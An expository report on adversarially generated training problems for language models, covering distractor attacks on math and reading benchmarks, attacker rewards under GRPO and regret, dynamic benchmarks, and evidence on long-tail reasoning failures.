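# Adversarially generated training problems and long-tail reasoning failures

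## Training problems written to make a model fail

Adversarially generated training problems are exercises that a person or a program writes to make a language model answer wrongly. Developers then train that model, or another one, on them. They hope the exercises will cover unusual kinds of problem that standard collections leave out, and that practicing on them will improve the model's reasoning in general.

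An irrelevant detail can be enough to make a model answer wrongly. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, double Friday's number, for a total of 190. The researchers added a remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average, which doesn't change the total. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B each worked out all three days correctly, but then subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

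Both models date from 2024, but the mistake persists in at least some later ones. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on sixty graduate microeconomics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage. The models got 58.7 percent of the clean versions right on average. Adding the passage lowered their average accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 did worse with it. Models that reason at length by default lost about as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode. On simpler word problems, *DAGGER* (2026) reports losses of 14 to 20 points for reasoning models.

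This work involves three roles. The *attacker* is the person or model that writes or alters problems to make another model fail. In the kiwi case, it was the research team. The *solver* is the model that tries to answer, and is usually the one developers then train. The *judge* is a model or program that decides whether a problem is valid (well posed, with a determinate answer) and whether the solver answered it correctly.

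The judge needs to reject additions that change a problem's answer, because otherwise the solver trains on a wrong answer key. In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo act as both the attacker, which adds distracting conditions, and the judge. In one clever addition, to a problem about eating large and small pizzas, the attacker mentioned how many slices a medium one has. Llama2-7B's accuracy fell from 62 percent on the original problems to 40 percent on the altered ones. Other additions were broken. In a problem about Betty saving for a $100 wallet, the attacker had her grandparents chip in an extra $2 for good grades, which cut the amount she still needed from $5 to $3. The judge rejected that draft. It also rejected an addition to a problem about lottery tickets, but its explanation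 referred to a three-digit serial number that appears nowhere in the problem.

### Why a high score can mislead

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with known answers that developers use to score and compare models. GSM8K, the benchmark behind the kiwi problem, has 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions. All are grade-school problems that can be solved with the four arithmetic operations. When an attacker starts from a benchmark's questions or copies its format, that benchmark is the *source benchmark*.

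A model can score well on GSM8K because it saw the test questions during training, a problem known as contamination. Mirzadeh and colleagues looked for signs of this by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generating fifty versions of each with new names and numbers. The versions require the same reasoning, so scores should stay the same. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the scores on the variants. Contamination would explain that, though the gap was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o and Llama3-8B.

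Llama3-8B coped with new numbers but still subtracted the small kiwis, so something other than leaked test questions must explain that error. The likely cause is a regularity in the benchmark. Yang and colleagues note that most collections of word problems contain only the information needed for the solution. A model that uses every number it is given will do well on such a collection but fail when a problem includes an irrelevant number. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, describe the same pattern in several other language tasks, where models succeed through associations that hold in one dataset but not more widely.

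Mirzadeh and colleagues go further and conclude that the models they tested do not reason in any formal sense, but this doesn't necessarily follow from the results. A solver could understand addition but habitually choose the wrong numbers to add, and the kiwi answers look a lot like that.

The problem here is *distribution shift*, a change between training and use in which kinds of problems a solver meets and how often. A benchmark's training and test questions normally come from the same mix, so a habit that works on the first set also works on the second. In covariate shift, the mildest variety, the frequencies of the problems change but the right answer to each stays the same (P(x) changes while P(y|x) does not). Arithmetic fits this description. Even so, Kaushik and colleagues point out that learning a classifier robust to distribution shift is impossible without further assumptions,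 so anyone who trains a solver on an attacker's problems is guessing which shift is coming.

### Two ways to train on the attacker's problems

*Fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Here each example pairs a problem with a worked solution, and training makes the model more likely to produce that solution, word by word. The model therefore also learns to imitate any mistakes in the solution.

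*Reinforcement learning with checked answers* (papers usually write "verifiable rewards") needs no worked solutions. The solver writes its own attempts, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The method suits mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. Its weakness is that the program checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof.

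The standard algorithm is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which came out of the DeepSeekMath project in 2024. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, set out how it works. For each problem the solver samples a group of answers, say eight, and each gets a reward R of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares every answer with the rest of its group by computing an *advantage*:

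A = (R − m) / (s + ε)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. If two of the eight answers are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. A clipping rule limits the gain from changing the solver a lot in one update, and a penalty keeps the solver close to a reference copy of the model.

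If all eight answers are wrong, R equals m for each of them, so every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight are right. Under GRPO, an attacker that writes impossible problems is therefore as useless as one that writes trivial ones. A useful problem has a *solve rate* (the fraction of the solver's sampled attempts that are correct) strictly between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning doesn't have this restriction, because the solution comes with the problem.

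In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on training data full of distracting text. They tested the trained models on eleven datasets to which a model had added misleading passages that resemble the question. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 24.6 before training, 16.7 after fine-tuning and 31.5 after reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. But on the same test, fine-tuning raised the average of another small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, from 6.3 to 14.7. These averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down sharply, so it would be unwise to infer a general ranking of the two methods from them.

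Fine-tuning requires worked solutions, which a stronger model often writes. Training on a stronger model's solutions is called *distillation*, and it can improve a weaker model even when the problems are ordinary. If a solver improves after fine-tuning on an attacker's problems with a stronger model's solutions, the gain may therefore come from the solutions rather than from problems that target failures. To separate the two effects, one has to train a second copy of the solver on ordinary problems with solutions from the same stronger model, and compare the results. Reinforcement learning on the solver's own attempts largely avoids this issue because it doesn't use a stronger model's solutions.

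The attacker doesn't have to be a strong model, apparently because writing a misleading hint is easier than solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write such hints, which lowered GPT-5.1's average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 39.6 to 35.7 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 78.4 to 73.2 percent.

### Distractor sentences and the first attackers

Much of this work goes back to Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), which used SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading system of the day correctly answered John Elway. Jia and Liang then appended a sentence to the paragraph saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, and the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

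They produced these sentences with a mostly automatic process. A program changes names, numbers and other key words in the question to make it a question about something else. It then makes up an answer of the right type and combines the two into a statement. Crowdworkers fix the grammar and remove any sentence that contradicts the true answer. The attacker then tries the remaining sentences on the solver and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When people saw one of these sentences chosen at random, their score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2, so the problems were still fair.

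This differs from the better-known attacks on image classifiers, in which the attacker adds noise too faint for a person to see. Those classifiers are too sensitive, because their output changes even though the picture still shows the same thing. The systems Jia and Liang tested had the opposite weakness, which they call overstability. A careful reader can see that the Champ Bowl sentence concerns a different game and dismiss it, but the system treated it as if it concerned the same one.

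Attacker-written reasoning problems also differ from red-teaming prompts, which safety testers write to get harmful output that a model should have refused to produce. A reasoning attacker tries to get a wrong answer, so a problem is valid only if it has a right answer, and the failure is fixed when the solver finds it.

Jia and Liang built their attacker mainly to evaluate systems. Another 2017 project, the Build It Break It shared task (a research competition on a common problem), had already combined attacks with training. As Kaushik and colleagues describe it, some teams trained models as "builders", while others, the "breakers", wrote difficult examples for later training. The teams worked on sentiment analysis (is this review favourable?) and a form of semantic role labelling (who did what to whom?). Breakers used minimal pairs, two nearly identical sentences designed to cause errors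 in a system that misses the difference. Later projects such as Adversarial NLI repeated the cycle of attacking and retraining over several rounds with paid human writers.

### The claim in three links

People who now train solvers this way usually want more than protection against one trick. Anantha, Hor and colleagues (2025), in *NanoFlux*, put it explicitly, crediting attacker-made problems with addressing the "long tail" of reasoning challenges that benchmarks often miss. The *long tail* is the many kinds of problem that are each rare in use but together make up a sizeable share of it. For the claim to hold, three things have to be true:

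1. Attackers find failures that the source benchmark lacks.
2. Those failures belong to the part of the tail that matters in use.
3. Training on them improves the solver's performance on other problems.

Of these claims, the one that attackers find new failures looks the safest. The kiwi problem and the Champ Bowl sentence are both examples. A competent judge still has to check that each problem is valid, because the solver's answer doesn't match the key in either case, whether the problem is invalid or the failure is new.

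It is much less clear whether these failures matter in use, because an attacker is rewarded for wrong answers, not for realism. Jia and Liang ran a second attacker that could append any ten words, grammatical or not. It produced gibberish built largely from the question's own words, and the average score of four systems dropped to 6.7. This attack was far more effective than the one using sensible sentences, but the gibberish is close to worthless as a sample of what users type. Failures caused by irrelevant facts seem more likely to matter, since, as Lee and colleagues argue, deployed systems have to handle stray documents and old chat history. That is plausible, but a model's score on such material doesn't measure how often users run into it.

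Training on adversarial problems could improve a model's performance on other problems even if the failures they expose are rare in use, because odd problems might still be good practice. It can also fail to do so even when the earlier links in the argument hold, as Jia and Liang found. They retrained one system on SQuAD plus their automatically generated distractor sentences, and its score against the original attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. Then they changed the attack slightly, using new fake answers and placing the distractor sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. The retrained system scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the system without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a few stock answers.

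*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) proposed putting the distractor in random places and varying the fake answers so that these shortcuts stop working. That makes it harder for the solver to overfit one attacker. But a gain against a more varied attacker on SQuAD paragraphs doesn't show that the solver has improved on other kinds of problems. Establishing the third link requires a *transfer test*, an evaluation on problems that come from neither the source benchmark nor the attacker.

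## Theory: when searching for failures reaches rare problems

A made-up example shows how much a fair benchmark can miss. Suppose people bring a solver 1,000 rare kinds of problem, and each kind makes up one in 5,000 of all the questions they ask. Together the rare kinds are 20 percent of use. A developer builds a benchmark by drawing 1,000 questions at random from real use. The chance that it contains no question of one given rare kind is

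(1 − 1/5000)^1000 ≈ 0.82

so on average about 819 of the 1,000 kinds are absent. The benchmark isn't biased, since about 200 of its questions do come from the tail, as they should. But those questions cover only 181 kinds, and the absent kinds account for 16.4 percent of use.

Drawing more random questions covers the rare kinds slowly. It takes about 3,500 questions to cover half of them and about 15,000 to cover 95 percent. Four-fifths of those questions are common ones that the solver can probably answer already, and people who use attackers hope to skip them.

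### How search can beat sampling

Suppose the developer trains a solver on those 1,000 questions, and it then fails on exactly the 819 rare kinds it hasn't seen. Another 1,000 random questions would reach about 148 of those kinds. An ideal attacker writes only questions the solver gets wrong, and each question is equally likely to come from any of the missing kinds. Its 1,000 questions would reach about 578 of them.

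An attacker's advantage over random testing grows as failures get rarer. If a solver fails on a share ε of questions, random testing takes about 1/ε questions to find one failure. If the solver fails on a share q of the attacker's questions, the attacker needs about 1/q. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) compared random testing with guided search on two simulated tasks, driving a car and keeping a humanoid upright. A typical trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and guided search found a fall after a median of 33. In the driving task, random testing took about 1,000 episodes to find a crash, and guided search took 5. The median speed-ups were 3,100-fold for the humanoid and 198-fold for the car.

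They achieved this by training a network to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely the agent was to fail. The search draws a batch of random starting conditions, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide training data for the predictor, so they used data from earlier versions, which failed more often. The researchers acknowledge that this works only if the earlier versions fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures.

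The batch also has to contain the rare kind of problem. Picking the best of n random candidates can multiply the frequency of any kind by at most n, so with batches of 100, it takes at least 50 batches on average to select one problem of a kind that makes up one in 5,000 questions. A language model acting as attacker draws from the problems it tends to write rather than from real use. If it writes a certain kind once in a million drafts, the first example takes about a million drafts to appear. Reinforcement learning can make such drafts more common once they appear, but it can't reward a draft the attacker never produced, so kinds outside the attacker's range stay missing.

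An attacker can also find failures quickly without covering many kinds of problem. Uesato and colleagues note that, if the failure probabilities are known, the quickest way to find one failure is to run the agent repeatedly on the single starting condition where it is most likely to fail. That makes sense for a safety test but is a bad way to generate training data. An attacker that keeps returning to the same 50 kinds covers at most 50 of the missing 819, fewer than the 148 that plain random sampling covers.

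Collecting failures also doesn't show how often each would occur in use. In the simulator experiments, the researchers knew how often each starting condition arises naturally, so they could give less weight to failures that the search had oversampled and get an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. Nobody has that distribution for the reasoning problems people will bring to a language model.

### What one rare example is worth

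Even a good attacker may find only one example of a kind of problem missing from the training data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives the best-known argument that a single example can matter. He wanted to explain why image classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly, including outliers, still do well on new images.

His model divides the data into subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. Each subpopulation gets a random frequency from a long-tailed list, and the learner doesn't know which got which. All members of a subpopulation share a label, and in the case that interests Feldman the learner can't predict that label well from the other subpopulations. The training set consists of n independent random draws. For examples that appear exactly once in it, he proves that

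expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The ratio τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it turned up exactly once. Getting a once-seen example wrong therefore costs, on average, the whole share of future questions that resemble it. The example might come from an unusual subpopulation with a frequency near 1/n, which is worth learning, or from a freak that will never come back. The learner can't distinguish them after one sighting, so it does best to memorise both.

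Not fitting examples that appear only once can raise error substantially. Feldman considers a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i, with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples. About 17 percent of the examples appear once. With ten classes, a learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable error of about 15 percent. But the increase depends on the shape of the tail. If there are common subpopulations and extremely rare ones but none with a frequency around 1/n, he shows that ignoring once-seen examples barely raises the error, even if there are many of them.

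In the running example, about 164 rare kinds appear exactly once among the 1,000 questions. Good-Turing estimation, explained in the next section, uses this count to estimate the missing share of use. If the remaining 80 percent of use consists of common kinds, τ₁ is about 1/5000, and a solver that ignored the 164 kinds would lose 3.3 points. The 819 unseen kinds are a bigger problem, but the "lowest achievable error" already includes the error on them, because under Feldman's assumptions no learner can do well on them without more data. This gives some support to adversarial generation, since one example of a new kind could lower the error by that kind's entire frequency.

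The theorem doesn't cover an attacker's examples. One appearance in a random sample is evidence that a subpopulation isn't extremely rare. But when an attacker produces an example, it is evidence that the attacker can write such a problem and that the solver fails on it, whether that kind of problem makes up one in 5,000 questions or one in a trillion.

The theorem also has little bearing on reasoning. Memorising a label is enough when every member of a subpopulation shares it, but changing the numbers in the kiwi problem changes the answer, so memorising 190 is useless and the solver needs a procedure. Feldman's argument is also strongest when unseen kinds are unpredictable, whereas people hope that a reasoning model will solve an unfamiliar kind by combining familiar steps. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends his argument in this direction,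 suggesting that memorising rare examples helps a model handle combinations of them. If that holds for mathematical reasoning, it would considerably strengthen the case for attackers, but it doesn't follow from the original theorem.

The original claim has decent evidence where it applies. In follow-up work on image datasets, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorised examples lowered accuracy significantly, and that some removals hurt accuracy mainly on one similar-looking test image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also lists supporting results for language tasks, but notes that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong. An attacker without a competent judge supplies data with many wrong labels.

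### Average loss and worst-case loss

Whether an attacker helps also depends on what the developer wants to improve. Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss on a distribution P, where the loss ℓ is a penalty for bad answers:

minimise over θ: E_P[ℓ(θ; x)]

As Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, point out, a low average doesn't guarantee a low loss on every subpopulation. The worst-case objective replaces P with a set 𝒬 of distributions that the developer wants to be ready for:

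minimise over θ: the maximum over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x)]

When 𝒬 is a list of known groups, researchers call this group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) gives an algorithm that keeps a weight for each group and updates the weights and the model together.

An attacker acts as the inner maximum because it looks for the questions on which the solver currently does worst. Conditional value at risk is a related objective that needs no list of groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that it equals the average loss on the fraction of training points with the highest loss. Training on a solver's failures also emphasizes high-loss examples, but an attacker can add new points, while conditional value at risk can only reweight those already in the dataset.

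Suppose the solver in the running example scores 95 percent on common problems and 50 percent on every rare kind, for an average of 86. Adversarial training lifts the whole tail by 10 points and costs 1 point elsewhere. The net change is

0.20 × 10 − 0.80 × 1 = +1.2 points

The worst-case objective improves too, with the lowest score on any kind rising from 50 to 60. Now suppose the attacker reaches only a twentieth of the tail, the 50 favourite kinds from before. They make up 1 percent of use, so the net change is

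0.01 × 10 − 0.80 × 1 = −0.7 points

The worst case doesn't improve, because 950 kinds are still at 50 percent. If the untouched rare kinds also lose a point, the net loss is nearly 0.9 points. Without that extra loss, the attacker would have to reach 400 kinds, two-fifths of the tail, to break even. The 10-point gain and 1-point loss are invented, but a developer who tests only on the attacker's problems would see the same 10-point gain whether the overall effect was +1.2 or −0.7 points.

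A developer could reasonably target the worst case instead of the average, since some rare failures are much worse than others, but the worst-case objective has its own weakness. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022), group DRO can be overly pessimistic, and a few outlier groups can make the objective trivial. For example, if every answer key in one group is wrong, a good solver's loss on that group stays high, and improving on other groups doesn't change the maximum loss. Averaging over the k worst groups reduces this problem.

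### Why attackers drift toward impossible problems

An attacker that earns a reward of 1 for every wrong answer has an expected reward of 1 − p on a problem with solve rate p, which is highest at p = 0. The reward from a hard but solvable problem falls once the solver learns it, but an impossible problem always earns the full reward. The attacker's best strategy is therefore to generate impossible problems, from which the solver learns nothing under GRPO.

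Invalid problems accumulate even without this incentive, because people keep the problems that the solver misses. If 2 percent of a stream of questions have wrong answer keys, and the solver misses all of those plus 5 percent of the valid ones, then 29 percent of the recorded failures are invalid. The failures become worse training data as the solver improves. When it misses only 1 percent of the valid questions, the invalid share rises to 67 percent.

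*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) proves a version of this for repeated rounds. In its model, developers train a classifier, an attacker returns cases the classifier gets wrong, and the developers mix these into the data to train the next classifier. The final prediction is a vote among all the classifiers. If a share δ of the cases has random labels, and δ is larger than the error ε left after each round of training, those cases come to make up a substantial part of the training mix even when δ is small.

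With clean labels, the process does reduce error, but it can stall before the error reaches zero. If the starting data resemble the target distribution closely enough, three rounds reduce the majority vote's error from order ε to order ε². Ignoring constants, a 5 percent error could shrink to about a quarter of a percent. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong, and training each one on its predecessors' mistakes keeps that overlap small. But Shirali and colleagues construct cases in which the error never falls below ε²/8, no matter how many rounds follow. In their simulations on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and SNLI (sentence pairs to classify by logical relation), the error also levelled off above zero, even though they had set up the data so that a perfect classifier existed.

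This benefit is real and comes from searching for failures. But the proof assumes an attacker that returns the solver's errors in proportion to their frequency in the target distribution, so it never returns problems that nobody asks. An actual attacker can't do this without information about how people use the solver. The guarantee also covers only the vote, while developers tend to deploy a single model.

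### Rewarding problems at a solve rate of one half

The simplest remedy for impossible problems is to pay the attacker for variance in the solver's results. Let R be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, with solve rate p. Since R² = R, the averages of R² and R are both p, and

Var(R) = E[R²] − (E[R])² = p − p² = p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

The squared term is zero at p = 1/2 and positive everywhere else, so the variance peaks at 0.25 when the solver gets the problem right half the time. It falls to 0.09 at a solve rate of 10 or 90 percent and is zero at 0 and 100 percent. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) defines a question's "learnability" as this variance and estimates it by letting the solver try the question several times.

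Variance matters because GRPO learns from differences within a group of attempts. If a share m of the group is right, the average size of the advantages (ignoring the tiny constant) is 2√(m(1 − m)), which also peaks at one half. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) looks at the chance that a group of N attempts contains both right and wrong answers, which is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. With eight attempts, this is 99 percent at a solve rate of one half, 57 percent at one in ten and 8 percent at one in a hundred. In an idealised analysis without reward errors, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the size of a GRPO step on one problem is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2). By that formula, a problem with a solve rate of one in ten moves the solver about a fifth as far as one with a solve rate of one half.

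*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same idea to keep problems of intermediate difficulty and discard the rest. R-Zero, a self-play system described later in this report, builds it into the attacker's reward. Favoring intermediate difficulty is a sound way to avoid wasted computation, but a large update isn't necessarily useful. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* notes that the existing proof that maximum variance gives maximum expected improvement relies on a very simplified setting and strong assumptions. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* likewise treats a 50 percent pass rate as a target for the reward signal, not as a curriculum for all of training.

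The variance reward can also favor problems that teach nothing. A solver guessing the result of a coin flip is right half the time, so the question gets the highest possible variance even though it contains nothing to learn. An ambiguous problem with two plausible answers can have the same effect. The reward rules out problems the solver never gets right, but a judge is still needed, and the reward doesn't account for how often a kind of problem comes up in use.

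### Regret and a second solver

Another remedy is to pay the attacker only when some other solver succeeds. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, built such a system, PAIRED, for agents that navigate mazes. An attacker places the walls, the goal and the starting point. The solver in training (the "protagonist") and a second solver (the "antagonist") both attempt the maze, and the attacker's reward is

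regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

The attacker earns nothing from a maze with a walled-off goal, where both solvers score zero, or from a maze that both solve equally well. If faster solutions score higher, the attacker's best maze is the easiest one that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the attacker has to find a harder one.

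Regret is the gap between a solver's score and the best achievable score, for which the antagonist's score stands in. Dennis and colleagues give an example of how minimising the largest regret differs from worst-case training. One policy scores 0 in two environments, while another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. A worst-case rule picks the policy that always scores 0, because its lowest score is higher. Minimising the largest regret picks the other policy, whose regret is at most 1, compared with 100 for the policy that always scores 0. They also prove that if success and failure are far enough apart in score, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimising the largest regret selects such a policy. Right and wrong answers to a mathematics problem fit this description of success and failure well. The guarantee for PAIRED itself requires the three players to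 reach an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues admit that such training may not converge.

Dennis and colleagues then tested the trained agents on mazes designed by hand. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents whose attacker simply minimised their score and none for agents trained on random layouts. In another, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 percent of trials and the other two groups in none. This is fairly convincing evidence of transfer, though each figure is based on ten trials for each of five training runs, and the test did not include tasks other than mazes.

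Dennis and colleagues also found a practical limit on what an attacker can discover. In an alternative design, the attacker chose what to put in each square of the grid, one at a time. Agents trained that way solved mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the normal design. They suspect that the untrained attacker produced mostly impossible mazes, so neither solver ever succeeded and the attacker had no regret to learn from. An attacker has to produce some solvable problems by chance before a reward can guide it to better ones.

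For language models, the attacker gets no reward for a valid problem that the second solver also fails, even if people ask it every day. Luck can also inflate the reward, because PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best score over several attempts minus the protagonist's average. This is harmless in a maze, where nobody reaches the goal by guessing. On the coin-flip question, however, four attempts give the antagonist a 94 percent chance of at least one right answer while the protagonist averages 50 percent, so the attacker would get a substantial reward for a worthless problem.

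### Why no method is safe against every shift

Even with better rewards, the solver will meet problems its developer didn't train it on, and this is the deepest difficulty. According to Kaushik and colleagues, language researchers usually tacitly assume that every question has one right answer and that the answer is the same wherever the question appears. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that even together these assumptions aren't enough to guarantee that a solver will do well on such problems.

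The counterexample uses evenly spaced points on a line. The training data contain every second point, all labelled 0, and the test data contain the points in between, all labelled 1. No point changes its label, and the two sets are so interleaved that their distributions are almost identical by a standard measure. The learner has to choose a cutoff, labelling everything to the left 1 and everything to the right 0. Each set has a cutoff that labels it perfectly, but the one that fits the training data gets nearly all the test points wrong, and the learner could not have detected this from the training labels.

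No single cutoff works for both sets in this example. Assuming that one exists, but no longer assuming that the sets are similar, isn't enough either. Ben-David and colleagues prove that without labelled examples from the target distribution, neither combination of assumptions guarantees success for any algorithm. They also examine reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence so that the data look more like the target. Reweighting can greatly help on one task and badly hurt on another, even when the two tasks have indistinguishable training data. Training on an attacker's problems also changes how much influence different examples have, usually with less information about the target.

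So there can't be a general proof that training on failures improves a solver on other problems. A proof would have to assume some relation between the attacker's problems and the ones people bring, and people disagree about that relation. The theory lets a developer work out what would have to be true, such as reaching 400 of the 1,000 kinds in the running example, and then measure it.

Guarantees become possible if the learner may decline to answer and can see the test questions, without their answers, in advance. Under those conditions, *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) proves error bounds that hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the learner. These bounds are weaker than the usual ones, at order √(d/n) instead of d/n, where n is the number of labelled examples and d measures the complexity of the classifiers. Ignoring constants, a usual bound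 of 1 percent becomes 10 percent. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) adds that such guarantees are impossible without unlabelled test examples, even for classifiers as simple as intervals on a line. Declining a strange question prevents a wrong answer but doesn't teach the solver the right one. Still, a log of real questions, even without answers, gives a developer part of what these guarantees require.

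## Defining and measuring the long tail

In the running example, a kind of problem is rare if people seldom ask it. Papers about the long tail often mean something else, partly because web text is much easier to get than a record of what people ask. Four meanings are common:

1. *Rare in use.* People seldom bring this kind of problem to the solver.
2. *Rare in training text.* Few documents in the training data deal with it. *RPDR* (2026), for instance, calls a factual question long-tail if its subject appears less often than a chosen threshold.
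3. *Hard for the model.* The model answers wrongly or with low confidence.
4. *Unlike known questions in structure.* The solution takes steps, or a combination of steps, that known questions don't require.

An attacker looks for problems that are hard for the model, but training on them is supposed to help with problems that are rare in use. Rare problems aren't always hard. Acronyms made from the second letter of each word are rare in web text, and presumably few users want them, but McCoy, Yao and colleagues found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) that OpenAI's o1 got 99.9 percent of them right.

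Models also fail on everyday questions. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 open models on human-written quiz questions. The models did well on science and encyclopedic topics but struggled with popular culture. On their weak topics, they did about as badly on easy questions as on difficult ones, while people's accuracy declined gradually as the questions got harder. A human sense of difficulty therefore wouldn't have predicted the models' failures.

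In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, to capitalise book titles. When the model reasoned step by step, it got 26.7 percent of the ordinary requests right and 53.1 percent of an unusual version that involved capitalising the last word. When it answered directly, it got 87.5 percent of the ordinary requests right and 47.8 percent of the unusual ones. Even for a single model, then, the rare version of a task can be harder or easier depending on the prompt.

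"Hard for the model" is also ambiguous. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes outright failure at a task from performance that looks adequate but deteriorates when a detail changes. A benchmark with one version of each problem can detect only outright failures.

### Does rarity in training text cause errors?

The early evidence that it does is strong. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied GPT-J-6B, a model trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile, gave the model multiplication problems, and computed

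gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, the model got 35.9 percent of the products right, and the gap was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, accuracy was 88.2 percent and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers each appear in the Pile millions of times.

Frequency may not explain the whole gap, because common numbers also tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 67. The gap nearly disappeared on one task, converting decades to years, which the model did almost perfectly after eight examples. That task only requires adding a zero, and a model that has learned a procedure like this should do about as well on uncommon numbers as on common ones.

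Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, dealt with such confounds better, but they studied factual knowledge rather than reasoning. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B's accuracy was 25 percent on questions with about 10 such documents and over 55 percent on those with about 10,000. They then retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, and its accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had lost many documents. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions weren't harder in themselves.

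*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tests reasoning by pairing common tasks with rare ones that take the same steps. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 is common in web text because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. GPT-4 did this correctly for 328 but failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead. It correctly translated 42 percent of sentences into the most common variant of Pig Latin and 23 percent into a rare one. Its accuracy also depended on the wording of the answer. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. McCoy and colleagues attribute these effects to the model's training to predict the next word, which biases it toward probable text even when the task has only one right answer.

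Training for reasoning weakened the effect but did not remove it. When the team repeated the tests on o1, the model scored about the same on the common and rare versions of each task. A gap reappeared when they made the tasks harder, for example by using words that all start with the same letter in a test of sorting into reverse alphabetical order. o1's cipher accuracy still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) similarly found that o4-mini was much better than GPT-4o at Atbash, a rarer relative of the Caesar cipher. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning mode, did better than both.

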